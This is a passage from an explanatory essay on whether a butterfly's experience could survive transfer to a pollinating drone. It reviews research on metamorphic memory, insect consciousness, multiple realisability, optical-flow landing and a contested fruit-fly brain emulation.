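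In a butterfly, the psychological links may be only a few learned associations and whatever it was doing at the time. If only these links matter, moving to the drone might preserve most of what matters in surviving an ordinary night, but mainly because an ordinary night preserves so little. This makes Parfit's view less persuasive for simple animals. A swallowtail with no plans and hardly any memories could still have pain or pleasure ahead of it, and Williams's case suggests that its future pain would be its own even if no psychological links remained. A follower of Parfit can reply that the pain would be just as bad whoever felt it.

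### A physicist's argument against copies

Knight (2020), in *Relativistic Implications for Physical Copies of Conscious States*, argues that nobody can copy a conscious state at all. The argument assumes that copying is possible and tries to derive a contradiction:

1. Alice's conscious state depends entirely on some physical state, so recreating that physical state anywhere recreates Alice.
2. Someone recreates it in two places so far apart that no signal can pass between them during the experiment. According to special relativity, there is then no absolute fact about which copy came first.
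3. Random events make the copies diverge, so that one sees a red flower, for example, and the other a blue one.
4. Alice must experience both, neither, or just one of these.
5. She cannot experience neither, because each copy would have been enough by itself and the other is too far away to interfere.
6. She cannot experience just one, because nothing could select it. Nature can't favour the first copy if neither is first.
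7. She cannot experience both, because what she experienced in one place would then depend on events in the other.

Knight makes a similar argument about copies at different times, where a later copy would have to affect an earlier one. Since anyone can copy a program, Knight concludes that running one cannot produce consciousness, and that uploading and conscious computers are probably impossible.

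The seventh step is weak. Relativity rules out a single experience that combines the red flower and the blue one, but Alice might have two separate experiences that do not affect each other, as Zuboff's concert-goer does. Knight dismisses arguments about fission as irrelevant because they assume that copying is possible. But Knight makes the same assumption to derive the contradiction, and so has to rule out every account of what would follow from copying, including the accounts in those arguments.

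The first step has a more serious problem. Knight defines a conscious state so that no two people can ever be in the same one. Without that definition, recreating the physical state might produce a new subject with an experience of the same kind. One copy would then see red and the other blue, without contradiction. Knight responds that if nothing physical carries Alice's identity, her conscious states cannot be copied anyway. That is true on Knight's definition, but it means only that nobody can copy being Alice. A program might still produce a new subject on every computer that ran it, so the conclusion about conscious computers does not follow.

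The argument works much better against the non-branching rule. If engineers ran the copy on a planet many light years away, the rule would imply that the butterfly's subject had ended because of an event that could not yet have affected it.

### From caterpillar to moth

Every butterfly has already been through a drastic change of body and brain. If memories survive that change, one might think the same subject does too. Blackiston, Casey and Weiss (2008), in *Retention of Memory through Metamorphosis*, tested whether a moth, the tobacco hornworm, remembers what it learned as a caterpillar.

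Researchers exposed caterpillars in their fifth and final growth stage to the smell of ethyl acetate for ten seconds, then to the smell and a mild electric shock together for another ten. They did this eight times in one day. The next day, each caterpillar had ten minutes in a dark Y-shaped chamber with the smell in one arm and ordinary air in the other. Of 41 trained caterpillars, 78% chose ordinary air. Caterpillars that had received only the shock, only the smell, or neither showed no preference.

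About a month after training, when the insects had become adult moths, they took the same test, and 77% of the 27 trained ones chose ordinary air. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 200 experiments. Traces of the smell on the pupal case do not seem to explain the result, since washing the cases of trained insects did not remove the aversion and putting the smell on the cases of untrained ones did not create it.

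Caterpillars trained earlier, in their third stage, still avoided the smell in their fifth stage but not as moths. Blackiston and colleagues suggest that the early memory may depend on neurons whose branches are cut back in the pupa, and the later one on neurons that remain intact, but they did not test this directly. They also had only 15 early-trained moths, and 12 would have had to choose ordinary air for a statistically significant result, so the experiment could easily have missed a preference as strong as the one in the later-trained group.

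Research on fruit flies gives more reason for caution. *Metamorphosis of memory circuits in Drosophila reveals a strategy for evolving* (Truman, Price and colleagues, 2023) traced 28 of the 32 types of neuron that carry signals into and out of the main compartments of the larva's mushroom bodies. Some of these neurons die, some stay, and some move to other circuits, and no pairing of an input neuron with an output neuron survives into the adult. Thum and Gerber (2023) write in *The making of a maggot brain* that larval memories seem to be either wiped out or at least massively reconfigured.

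Poppinga, Mika and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for aversive associative olfactory memory through metamorphosis in Drosophila*, trained fly larvae with shocks or strong salt. The larvae remembered the training five hours later, but the adults showed no sign of it, even when a genetic change largely stopped one major class of mushroom-body neurons from being cut back. This conflicts with an earlier study, which found that such memories did survive in fruit flies. Poppinga and colleagues could not tell whether the adults had lost the memories or just could not retrieve them, and they allow that moths may differ from flies.

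There is less evidence about butterflies. *Pupal and Adult Experience Affect Adult Response to Food Odour Components* reports that in one species, *Tirumala limniace*, smells experienced as a pupa affected the adult's food preferences, but this does not show that a butterfly remembers being a caterpillar.

Even a clear memory would not settle whether the caterpillar and the moth are one subject. The moths' behaviour shows that learning survived, but not that moths or caterpillars have subjective experience. A drone copied from the moth could have the same aversion while the moth was still alive, yet it would be separate from the moth. Levin considers memory a good candidate for what makes a self last through metamorphosis, but also cites experiments that moved memories between animals by transplanting brain tissue or molecules. An animal that receives a memory this way does not become the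 donor.

Forgetting does not show that the subject has changed either. The hornworms trained early were like the student with the library fine. They still remembered their lesson in the final caterpillar stage, and moths can remember lessons learned in that stage, but as moths they apparently did not remember the early lesson. Nobody would conclude that the moth was a different animal from the young caterpillar.

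An animal survives having its brain rebuilt during metamorphosis, which may still seem to make the move to a drone more plausible. But Truman and colleagues report that most larval neurons persist in fruit flies. For those insects, at least, Levin exaggerates when he describes the caterpillar's brain as largely destroying itself before an entirely different one forms. The animal also has a living body throughout. Gradually replacing the brain with chips would resemble metamorphosis at least in keeping a working system going, but a scan that destroyed the brain would not.

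Metamorphosis also shows why copying a memory into a different body might not be enough. According to *Self-Improvising Memory*, a caterpillar's knowledge of how to crawl to a leaf is useless to a butterfly, which has different muscles, eyes and food, so any memory that survives has to be reinterpreted. A swallowtail's memory that purple flowers contain nectar would likewise be useless to a drone, which does not drink nectar. Engineers could change the memory to "purple flowers are worth pollinating", but the more they had to rewrite, the less the drone's psychology would be a continuation of the butterfly's.

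## Whether insects have a point of view

Copying a butterfly's experience into a drone, or matching it in one, is possible only if the butterfly has experience in the first place. Andrew Barron, a biologist, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, argued that insects do in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016). They meant experience of the most basic kind, which a creature could have without reflecting on it. The argument has three steps:

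1. In vertebrates, structures in and around the midbrain build a single model of the animal's body moving through its surroundings, weighted by what the animal needs.
2. Having such a model is enough for the capacity to have experience.
3. An insect's brain builds the same sort of model with different structures, so insects have the capacity too.

The model in the first step is a point of view in the sense used earlier. Most of the dispute is about the second step.

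### The same job in two kinds of brain

The midbrain lies beneath the cortex, the outer layer of a mammal's brain. Barron and Klein took their account of it from the neuroscientist Björn Merker. When an animal turns, the whole scene sweeps across its eyes, and it has to tell this apart from real movement around it. As Klein and Barron (2016) explain in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, it is more efficient to solve this problem once, in a model that combines the senses, than separately for each sense. The model also has to include the animal's needs if it is to help the animal choose what to do. Their comparison of the two kinds of brain covers four main jobs:

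| Job | Vertebrates | Insects |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the moving body among other things | Superior colliculus, in the roof of the midbrain | Central complex |
| Keeping track of hunger and other needs | Hypothalamus | Small clusters of neurons that adjust the activity of others |
| Learning from experience | Several sites in the midbrain and basal ganglia | Mushroom bodies |
| Choosing between possible actions | Basal ganglia | Protocerebrum, where signals from the other regions meet on their way to the muscles |

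Some of these matches have good support. When an insect turns, its brain predicts how the view will shift and cancels out that shift. The central complex can keep a record of the insect's heading for a while after the insect loses sight of what it was steering by. Hunger changes the output of the mushroom bodies, so signs of food attract an insect only if it needs to eat. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) describes these findings, and they are good evidence that insects represent things relative to their own position and needs. A butterfly very likely does so too, since it has both structures and a monarch can hold a remembered course.

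Merker himself had excluded insects, relying on a 1989 account in which local nerve centres along the body choose an insect's actions. Klein and Barron consider this account out of date, because a small injury near the central complex can leave an insect unable to act of its own accord.

Klein and Barron deny that the nematode worm *C. elegans* or box jellyfish have experience, because neither meets their criterion. The worm can learn and combines signals from several senses, but it can't tell where anything is. When it is starving, it moves about more and in random directions, whereas a hungry ant or bee heads for a place where it has found food before. Box jellyfish hunt with well-developed eyes, but each sense organ controls its own part of the body. Klein and Barron don't see it as a problem that a honeybee's brain has fewer than a million neurons and a human's has 86 billion, because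 they think the number of neurons matters only through its effect on how the brain is organised.

Klein and Barron's 2025 version of the theory starts from decisions. A foraging bee has to choose between nectar and pollen, save energy, avoid predators and decide when to go home. For each thing she could do next, her brain must estimate several values at once, which it can do only by putting signals from the senses, the body and memory into a common form. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. It represents the world "from here", without requiring any idea of a self. But they assume from the start that this kind of activity is sufficient for experience. The theory therefore describes an insect's point of view more fully, but the evidence that a point of view brings experience still has to come largely from people.

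### Whether the human evidence is good enough

Some of Merker's evidence came from children with hydranencephaly, who are born with severe damage to the cortex. Carers reported that the children turned towards things, seemed to recognise people and responded emotionally to their brothers and sisters. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, objects that these children have varying amounts of cortex left, which might explain what they can do. They also can't report their experiences, so researchers have to infer experience from behaviour, as they do with insects. Key, Zalucki and Brown (2021), in *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, add that Merker recorded his impressions of only five such children, without analysing their brain scans or measuring their responses.

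Blindsight creates another problem. Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess better than chance about what is there. Their midbrain is intact, so an intact midbrain does not seem to be enough for seeing.

Barron and Klein also cited brain scans of people waking from anaesthesia, which showed activity in the midbrain and very little in the cortex. Birch replies that there was still some activity in the cortex. The researchers who did the scans also treated opening the eyes on command as a sign of consciousness, although unconscious people sometimes respond to simple commands.

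In their reply to critics, *Insect consciousness* (2016), Klein and Barron distinguish the capacity for experience from its contents. Someone with blindsight, for example, has lost some visual contents but is still conscious. They add that an animal that has lost its cortex differs from one that never had one, because mammals may have come to depend on the cortex for jobs that older structures used to do.

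This is a fairly good answer to blindsight. But it doesn't provide the case the theory needs, a clearly conscious person with no working cortex, and it is hard to see how anyone could find one. Birch thinks the difficulty is general. We can be most confident about consciousness in people who can describe it, and they have the full human apparatus. The less a theory requires of a brain, the more its evidence has to come from people who can't describe their experience. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, points out that researchers also have to check any indirect sign of experience against people's reports before they can use it. Barron and Klein's second step is a reasonable hypothesis, but neuroscience has not established it.

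### The wiring of a fly

In *Phenomenal consciousness in insects?*, Key (2016) rejects the second step as a "false premise". Removing the superior colliculus from rodents and primates has only modest effects on their vision, but damage to the visual cortex can make a person blind.

Key and colleagues propose a different test. They think a brain can feel a stimulus only if it monitors its own processing of that stimulus, which takes at least two additional circuits. The first receives a copy of the signals entering a sensory pathway and predicts the pathway's output. Another region compares this prediction with the actual output, and the circuit uses the error to improve its next prediction. The second circuit monitors the first in the same way, but also uses information from the rest of the brain. Key and colleagues consider both circuits necessary but not sufficient for experience.

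Key and colleagues then looked for this arrangement in the pathways that fruit flies use to respond to harm. A larva that touches something dangerously hot bends and rolls like a corkscrew. Its nerve cord, which resembles a spinal cord, can produce this movement without the brain, and they found no monitoring circuits there. In the brain, some neurons do compare harmful signals with the output of the mushroom bodies, but these neurons are part of the learning process and don't monitor it from outside. In adult flies, electric shocks activate part of the central complex, and flies avoid shocks less when experimenters suppress the neurons there. The same neurons also help trained flies avoid a smell that used to come with a shock, even when there is no shock. Key and colleagues conclude that these neurons control movement and do not produce pain.

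That conclusion seems too quick, because the same neurons might do both. The test is also questionable. If damage to certain circuits disrupts pain in people, then human pain depends on those circuits, but another kind of brain might produce pain without them. We can't securely infer from humans what is enough for experience in insects, as Barron and Klein do, or what is necessary for it, as Key and colleagues do.

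Key and colleagues do not claim to have proved that insects feel nothing, and they accept that their model and the available maps of the fly's brain may be incomplete. They also examined only pain. If they are right, a butterfly might feel no pain when a bird tears its wing, but someone would still have to examine its visual pathways to learn whether it experiences the blue of a flower. Insect vision includes at least one kind of prediction, which cancels out the effect of the insect's own turning. Key and colleagues would not consider a single predictive circuit enough for awareness, since the human cerebellum has such circuits and is not needed for awareness.

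### What bees and flies do

Researchers have looked for signs of experience in insect behaviour for more than a century. In a 1902 essay, the Swiss psychiatrist Auguste Forel described training bees to visit one type of artificial flower. Other designs, even familiar ones, did not easily distract them. *The exploration of consciousness in insects*, a 2025 review by Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, treats this as evidence of top-down attention, in which what an animal is looking for affects what it selects. This is still attention in the thin sense. Forel thought that only humans had full consciousness, by which he meant the ability to introspect.

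Later experiments show more clearly that bees know what to look for. Honeybees can't learn to distinguish two camouflaged shapes, even after long training, but they can distinguish them accurately if they first learn the shapes without camouflage. In another experiment, bumblebees fed at yellow squares, a few of which held a model crab spider. When a bee landed on a square with a spider, padded pincers briefly trapped it. The bees later hesitated at every square and sometimes rejected safe ones. Chittka and colleagues compare this to hallucinating a spider, but a bee that had only become more cautious about doubtful shapes would make the same mistakes.

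Bumblebees also take their own size into account when they fly through a gap in a wall. Larger bees inspect a narrow gap for longer than smaller ones do, and a bee turns its body at an angle if the gap is close to its wingspan. This fits the idea that an insect represents its surroundings in relation to its own body.

Other studies test for something like emotion. Bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left had sugar water and a green one on the right had none. When they saw a turquoise target in the middle, they hesitated longer than at blue but less than at green. A surprise five-microlitre drop of sugar solution before the test made them approach the turquoise target sooner. Chittka and colleagues compare this to an optimist seeing a glass as half full.

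*Do bumble bees play?* (Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees would roll balls for no practical benefit. A clear path led from the nest to a feeding area, with nine small wooden balls that could roll on one side and nine fixed to the floor on the other. For three hours a day over 18 days, 45 tagged bees could go straight to the food or turn aside to the balls. A roll counted only if the bee approached the ball head-on, got on top of it and turned it for at least 0.4 seconds.

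*First ever study shows bumble bees play*, from Queen Mary University of London, reports that researchers recorded bumble bees rolling balls 910 times, with individual bees doing so between 1 and 117 times. The bees had as much food as they wanted, and their movements differed from those they use in feeding or mating. A second experiment compared 13 bees up to three days old with 33 more than ten days old, and the younger bees rolled more balls. In a third, 42 other bees had access to two chambers of different colours, only one of which contained balls. When the researchers later removed the balls and let the bees choose, the bees preferred the colour they associated with the balls.

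This preference is good evidence that rolling a ball is a reward for bees, in the sense that they return to things they associate with it. Whether they enjoy it is less clear. Some behaviour that looks emotional doesn't require a brain. Many animals stop trying to escape after repeated shocks they can't avoid, as though they had lost hope, and so do decapitated cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues discuss this case, but argue that many different signs together make experience in insects increasingly probable, though not certain. However, the signs they discuss are not a representative sample. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, which introduces the journal issue containing their review, reports that they admit their choice of topics was idiosyncratic.

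Sceptics often reply that engineers could build a robot that did all these things and nobody would think it was conscious. That reply doesn't help much here, because the question about the drone is partly whether such a machine would be conscious.

A more useful test for insects would be one that separates conscious from unconscious processing in people. When one tone differs from a series of identical tones, a person's brain responds to it even if the person is unconscious. A break in a longer pattern, such as CCCC after several rounds of CCCA, produces a further response linked to awareness. When Chittka and colleagues wrote their review, researchers had tested fruit flies only with the simpler kind of surprise, using coloured flashes. If flies also responded to breaks in a longer pattern, the evidence for experience would be stronger, though it would still depend on a comparison with humans.

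None of these experiments used butterflies. Most used bees, and much of the research on insect brains uses fruit flies. The review also covers ants, wasps, crickets and cockroaches, but bees and flies are the only insects among its keywords. Bees may be unusual. They have to find their way back to a nest, and Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that rolling balls could be practice for handling flowers. Swallowtails also visit flowers, but they have no nest to supply. The behavioural evidence therefore supports experience in butterflies only indirectly, while the anatomical argument extends to them more easily.

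### Three routes to experience

In *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, Mallatt and Feinberg (2021) consider all arthropods conscious, a group that includes butterflies and other insects as well as spiders and crustaceans. They consider an animal conscious if its brain builds detailed maps of the world from several senses and it can learn complex behaviour from rewards and punishments. By their account, only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) meet both conditions.

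These three groups share many other features. Their brains contain many neurons of many types, and pathways for different senses exchange signals. Rhythmic activity synchronises different brain regions. They have image-forming eyes, can attend selectively, and have large brain areas for memory. Vertebrates and arthropods also have neurons that mark things as good or bad, though nobody had looked for these in cephalopods.

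Mallatt and Feinberg hold that the last common ancestor of the three groups had no brain and no experience, and conclude that experience evolved three times. They explain the similarities by the constraints that each group faced. They give the example of drill bits for oil wells, which have to rotate and be made of diamond or hardened metal. Only two designs work well enough to use. There are also few ways to make an eye that forms an image, which would explain the similarity Putnam noted between octopus and mammal eyes. A butterfly's compound eye has many lenses, but it still needs corneas, lenses and light-sensitive cells. Long connections between neurons also use energy, which favours brains made of modules that process most information locally and send a summary elsewhere.

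Mallatt and Feinberg call their position constrained multiple realisability because they think a mental state can have only a few kinds of physical basis. Putnam's argument has usually led philosophers to expect many more.

The claim of three separate origins is open to doubt. Klein and Barron mention Strausfeld and Hirth's proposal that the insect central complex and the vertebrate basal ganglia descend from the same ancestral structure. If so, two of the three may share an origin, and the similarities between them would be weaker evidence of constraint.

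The argument may also be circular. Mallatt and Feinberg chose the three groups by their sensory maps and learning, and animals with those abilities tend to have elaborate senses, many neurons and a good memory, so the fact that the groups share these features does not show that the features produce experience. Key and colleagues object that even a mammal's spinal cord, which they take to feel nothing, contains converging sensory maps. *The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* uses a different criterion, a form of open-ended learning, and finds it in only some arthropods. Under that criterion, researchers would have to test what butterflies can learn before counting them as conscious.

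Critics also question whether these are different realisations of the same state. *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence* discusses the objection that insect pain and human pain might be two kinds of state because their physical bases differ. Mallatt and Feinberg reply that animals competing in the same world need the same psychological abilities to survive. *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* raises the opposite worry, that differences between nervous systems may be only variation within one type of physical basis. As with Putnam's octopus, the answer depends on how detailed the description is.

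If butterflies have experience, then experience does not require a cortex, billions of neurons or a brain laid out like ours. Their experience could still be very different from ours. Irwin (2020) argues in *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* that animals with different surroundings and abilities probably have many forms of consciousness. Klein and Barron go further, arguing that each insect perceives the world in its own way because what things mean to it depends on its present state and past experience. Two swallowtails might therefore experience the same flower differently.

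Like Putnam's examples, these animals all have nervous systems, so they leave open whether experience can exist without living cells. Mallatt and Feinberg list neurons and muscles among the constraints on consciousness. Consciousness may require them, or evolution may have had no alternatives, such as silicon chips, to work with. Klein and Barron place all existing machines below their threshold, as far as they know, because of how the machines are organised rather than what they are made of. Someone who accepts their argument about insects agrees that different structures can support experience by doing the same job, but can still believe that those structures must be made of living cells.

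## How much an insect and a machine have in common

Klein and Barron attribute experience to insects because of what an insect's brain does. In Macquarie University's *Insects could shed light on evolution of consciousness*, Barron compared the insect brain with the vertebrate midbrain: "It's doing the same job." A drone might do that job too, depending on how we describe it. The swallowtail and the drone match if the description is finding flowers and flying to them, but not if it also mentions nectar.

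### Hunger and corkscrews

Bechtel and Mundale (1997) raised this problem of grain against Putnam in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, arguing that he compared minds coarsely and brains finely. They based the objection on how neuroscientists work, and developed it further in 1999. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann divided the human cortex into 47 areas. He studied 55 species and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. Researchers still study vision in macaques to understand vision in people, which would be strange if vision depended on a different kind of brain state in each species.

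How much the butterfly and the drone have in common depends on how detailed the description is. "Moves towards a target" fits both of them, and also a guided missile. "Picks out one flower and lands on it" still fits both. "Seeks flowers when short of energy and leaves when full" fits the butterfly and the drone that recharges at flowers, but not the ordinary drone. A description that includes the proboscis and the six classes of light receptor fits only the butterfly. With enough detail, no two swallowtails would match, and a single swallowtail would not match itself a minute later.

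Bechtel and Mundale think the right grain depends on why someone is making the comparison. Human and octopus hunger are the same if we want to know whether an animal will look for food, but different if we want to know what it will eat and how it will find it. This is sensible advice for classifying brains, but it is less helpful with experience, because whether there is something it is like to be the drone presumably doesn't depend on what a researcher wants to know. A functionalist therefore has to say which grain matters for experience, and why.

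Other philosophers have questioned the objection to Putnam. A blog post, *What is "the grain problem"?*, points out that finer and finer kinds of seeing are easy to list (vision, colour vision, three-colour vision), but the matching list for brains is much less clear. *Testing Multiple Readability* argues that Bechtel and Mundale used the wrong evidence. Species that inherited a brain structure from a common ancestor will naturally use it in similar ways, so the useful evidence comes from similar traits that evolved separately. A drone has no ancestors, but its engineers may have copied an insect, and a copied similarity likewise doesn't show that the job can be done in only one way.

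Lawrence Shapiro approached the problem through corkscrews. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one don't remove corks in two different ways, because the choice of metal has no effect on how they work. A waiter's corkscrew and a winged one do, because their mechanisms differ. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* sets out a test that Shapiro and Thomas Polger later developed from this idea. Two things are different realisations of one function only if they meet four conditions:

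1. They belong together under one classification, such as what they do.
2. They belong apart under another, such as how they are built.
3. The features that set them apart are among the features that enable them to do the job.
4. They differ by more than the ordinary variation among things of one kind.

*On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017) applies similar reasoning to watches. Nobody would say that two watches keep time in different ways just because their hands differ slightly in length.

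According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shapiro thought this left defenders of multiple realisability with a dilemma. If two things share most of the features that matter for the job, there is only one realisation. If they share few, hardly any interesting generalisation will be true of both. One of his examples was that camera eyes and compound eyes both enable an animal to see, a kind of generalisation he called "numbingly dull". Mark Couch added that the eyes of primates and octopuses differ in what light they respond to and how quickly, so even their functions are similar but not identical.

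A drone's ordinary colour camera records red, green and blue, while a swallowtail's eye also detects ultraviolet and the angle of polarised light. Two flowers that look alike in the drone's images could therefore look different to the butterfly, if they look any way to it at all. This is a reason to doubt that the two would experience a flower in exactly the same way. The difference comes from their sensors rather than from neurons or silicon, and engineers could reduce it by giving the drone a camera that detects more of what the butterfly's eye does.

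Rosenberg (2001) replied that Shapiro had overlooked natural selection, the main source of multiple realisation in nature. Selection favours whatever produces a useful effect, regardless of the structure behind it, so we should expect structures that differ in ways that matter. *The Case for Multiple Realization in Biology* also argues that real examples are fairly easy to find, even by Polger and Shapiro's test. The dilemma is therefore best treated as a question to ask about each supposed shared function. Landing is a good test case because some insects and drones follow the same rule, which is precise enough to write as an equation.

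### Landing by optical flow

When an animal or a drone moves, the things around it move across its view. This apparent movement is called optical flow. As a bee descends towards a flower, the flower looks bigger and bigger. The rate at which it grows, relative to its present size in the image, is called the divergence:

divergence = descent speed ÷ height

Robohub's *Self-supervised learning of visual appearance solves fundamental problems of optical flow* (2021), by Guido de Croon and colleagues, explains that honeybees land by keeping the divergence, the ratio of their descent speed to their height, constant. A bee or a drone that keeps it at 0.2 per second descends at 2 metres per second at a height of 10 metres, 1 metre per second at 5 metres, and 2 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres. It slows down smoothly without having to measure its height or speed.

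But the signal is ambiguous, because different combinations of height and speed can produce the same optical flow. A drone descending at 2 metres per second from 10 metres has a divergence of 0.2 per second, and so does one descending at 4 metres per second from 20 metres. If they keep those speeds for a second, the first drops to 8 metres and the second to 16, and the landing spot becomes 1.25 times as wide in both drones' images.

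This matters because the drones need to respond differently. Suppose that a drone is following the rule and then brakes by half a metre per second:

| Height | Speed before braking | Divergence after braking |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 4 m/s | 0.175 per second |
| 10 m | 2 m/s | 0.15 per second |
| 1 m | 0.2 m/s | −0.3 per second (the drone is rising) |

This correction is small when the drone is high up, but near the ground it sends the drone back into the air, and an equally strong correction the other way sends it down again. De Croon's early flying robots went up and down like this just above the surface and never landed.

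De Croon and colleagues solved this problem by using the oscillations. How strongly a drone can respond before it starts to oscillate depends on its height, so the drone can roughly estimate its distance from the surface when an oscillation starts. It records what the surface looks like at that moment, such as how fine the texture of the grass is. After enough practice, it can judge distance from a picture and adjust its responses before it oscillates. The drones then landed faster and more smoothly. They also got better at detecting obstacles straight ahead, which are hard to detect with optical flow because they barely move across the view. In the obstacle tests, an ordinary commercial drone did all the computing on board.

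By Shapiro's standard, a bee and a drone that both keep the divergence constant are like the steel and aluminium corkscrews. One uses neurons and the other a processor, but they follow the same rule, and that rule explains the soft landing. A drone that measured its height with a distance sensor, like the flapping robot that landed on a sunflower, would be more like the winged corkscrew. So the bee may have more in common with the first drone than the two drones have with each other, at least in how they land.

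De Croon took the rule from bees, so the similarity doesn't show that evolution and engineering are bound to arrive at the same method. But the work on drones led de Croon and colleagues to a new hypothesis about bees. Honeybees also make various back-and-forth movements when they get to know a new place or an artificial flower, and they may be learning to see distance as the drones do. Researchers usually report how bees behave after this learning phase, so the hypothesis still needs testing. Even if it holds for bees, swallowtails may land differently.

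The drone estimates distance in terms of how strongly it can respond without oscillating, rather than in metres. The estimate therefore represents the surface in terms of what this particular machine can do, which is a small part of having a point of view. This alone doesn't show that the drone feels anything, but it brings the drone closer to the criterion that Klein and Barron apply to insects.

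### Whether a drone could meet the criterion for insects

Suppose the pollinating drone combines signals from its camera, gyroscopes and distance sensors into a single estimate of where it is, how fast it is moving and where the flowers are. The software also corrects the picture for the drone's own turns, as an insect's brain does. If an integrated model of a body moving through space were enough to make something capable of experience, this drone would be capable of experience. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to add another requirement to the criterion.

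Klein and Barron also require the model to reflect the animal's needs and help it choose between actions. *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* describes a later version of their view, in which the system also updates the expected value of each action from experience. The ordinary pollinating drone instead follows a fixed routine, and its software doesn't weigh finding a flower against any other need.

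The drone that recharges at flowers is a harder case. Its software could score each option on a single scale. At 60% battery, pollinating the next flower might score 5 and recharging 2, so the drone would pollinate. At 20%, pollinating would still score 5 but recharging would score 8, so it would recharge. If a charging point was broken, the software would lower that point's score and the drone would try another next time. This simple program uses the senses, an internal state and learned values to choose an action. Many people will find it hard to believe that adding it could give a drone subjective experience.

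Klein and Barron can reply that a foraging bee's choices are much richer. They model these choices as decision problems with several goals that can't be traded off at fixed rates. A starving bee, for example, might not give up a meal for any amount of pollen. But engineers can program choices like that too. If richness is the criterion, Klein and Barron need to say how much is enough, and give a reason other than that insects have it and drones don't.

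Klein and Barron exclude existing machines because of how they are organised, so they seem committed to accepting a machine with the right organisation as conscious. They don't think every kind of clever processing would be enough. In *What is it like to be a bee?* (Barron and Klein, 2018), they ask whether insects are "merely tiny robots" and distinguish feeling from the impressive computations that everyone agrees bees perform. Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness and Ego?* reports their suggestion that insect brains could help engineers design drones that choose their own paths, which isn't a claim that such drones would be conscious.

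Cruse and Schilling (2016) had already made the comparison with a network they built to control a robot. After adding certain features, they thought there was a strong case that it had access consciousness, which roughly means that information is available to the whole system for reasoning and action. They saw no such case for phenomenal consciousness, because nobody knows which neural activity produces experience. If that is a good reason to doubt that the robot has experience, it applies to the insect too.

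Cruse and Schilling also question whether insects need an integrated model of space to navigate. If insects don't need one, a drone with an explicit map might meet the spatial part of the criterion better than a butterfly. The evidence that insects track their heading and correct for their own turns makes it likely that they have some such model, but it doesn't show that a butterfly has anything as complete as the drone's map.

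The problem is again how detailed the description should be. Klein and Barron have to describe the midbrain's job loosely enough to include insects, whose brains have very different parts. The looser the description, the easier it is to build a machine that fits it. A more detailed description would exclude the machine but might exclude insects too. A description in between may include insects for a good reason, and weighing many needs against one another is a reasonable attempt at one. But evidence that this level of detail is what matters for experience would have to come from people, and the existing human evidence doesn't settle it.

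### The simulated fly

If nobody knows which level of detail matters, one response is to copy an insect as closely as possible. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, said it had done something like this with a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the simulation covers more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, the connections between neurons. In the company's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off itself, walks on and eats.

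The simulated brain comes from *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), which combines the fruit fly's connectome with a very simple model of a neuron. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that drifts back towards a resting level of −52 millivolts. When a connected neuron fires, it pushes the voltage up or down, and more synapses between the two produce a bigger push. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

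Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains how the team connected this brain to a simulated body. Every 15 milliseconds, the program goes through the same loop:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates which other neurons fire.
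3. The program reads a few of the neurons that send commands to the body, and translates their activity into instructions such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the body, which changes what the fly senses.

Engineers had already trained the walking controllers to imitate how real flies walk. A real fly has more than a thousand neurons that carry commands down from its brain, but the program uses only a handful. The team set, partly by hand, how strongly each of these affects the body. The company calls the visual system in the video "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

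*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that in a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn such commands into leg movements, and the simulation has none of them. It argues that the video would look much the same if a short list of rules replaced the brain model: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that a body with built-in walking can hide a brain model's mistakes, because even poorly timed signals produce normal steps.

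### What the 91% measures

Andregg did not define "behavior accuracy", and the company's technical account doesn't mention the figure. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, made the same complaint in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026). The most likely source is Shiu and colleagues' paper, which reports that 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. If so, the figure comes from a brain model without a body and doesn't measure how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

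Most of those predictions concern whether a particular type of neuron takes part in feeding or grooming. In the largest set of tests, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in real flies, one type at a time, and watched whether the fly raised its proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would have this effect and the other 95 would not. In the tests, 10 of the 11 did, as did 4 of the 95, so the model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. This is probably the source of the 95% accuracy that Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross mentions for the earlier, bodiless model in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*.

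These percentages make the model look better than it is, because only 14 of the 106 types of neuron raised the proboscis. Someone who predicted "no effect" every time would have been right about the other 92, or 87%. Shiu and colleagues reported that the model's accuracy was 84% without this set of tests.

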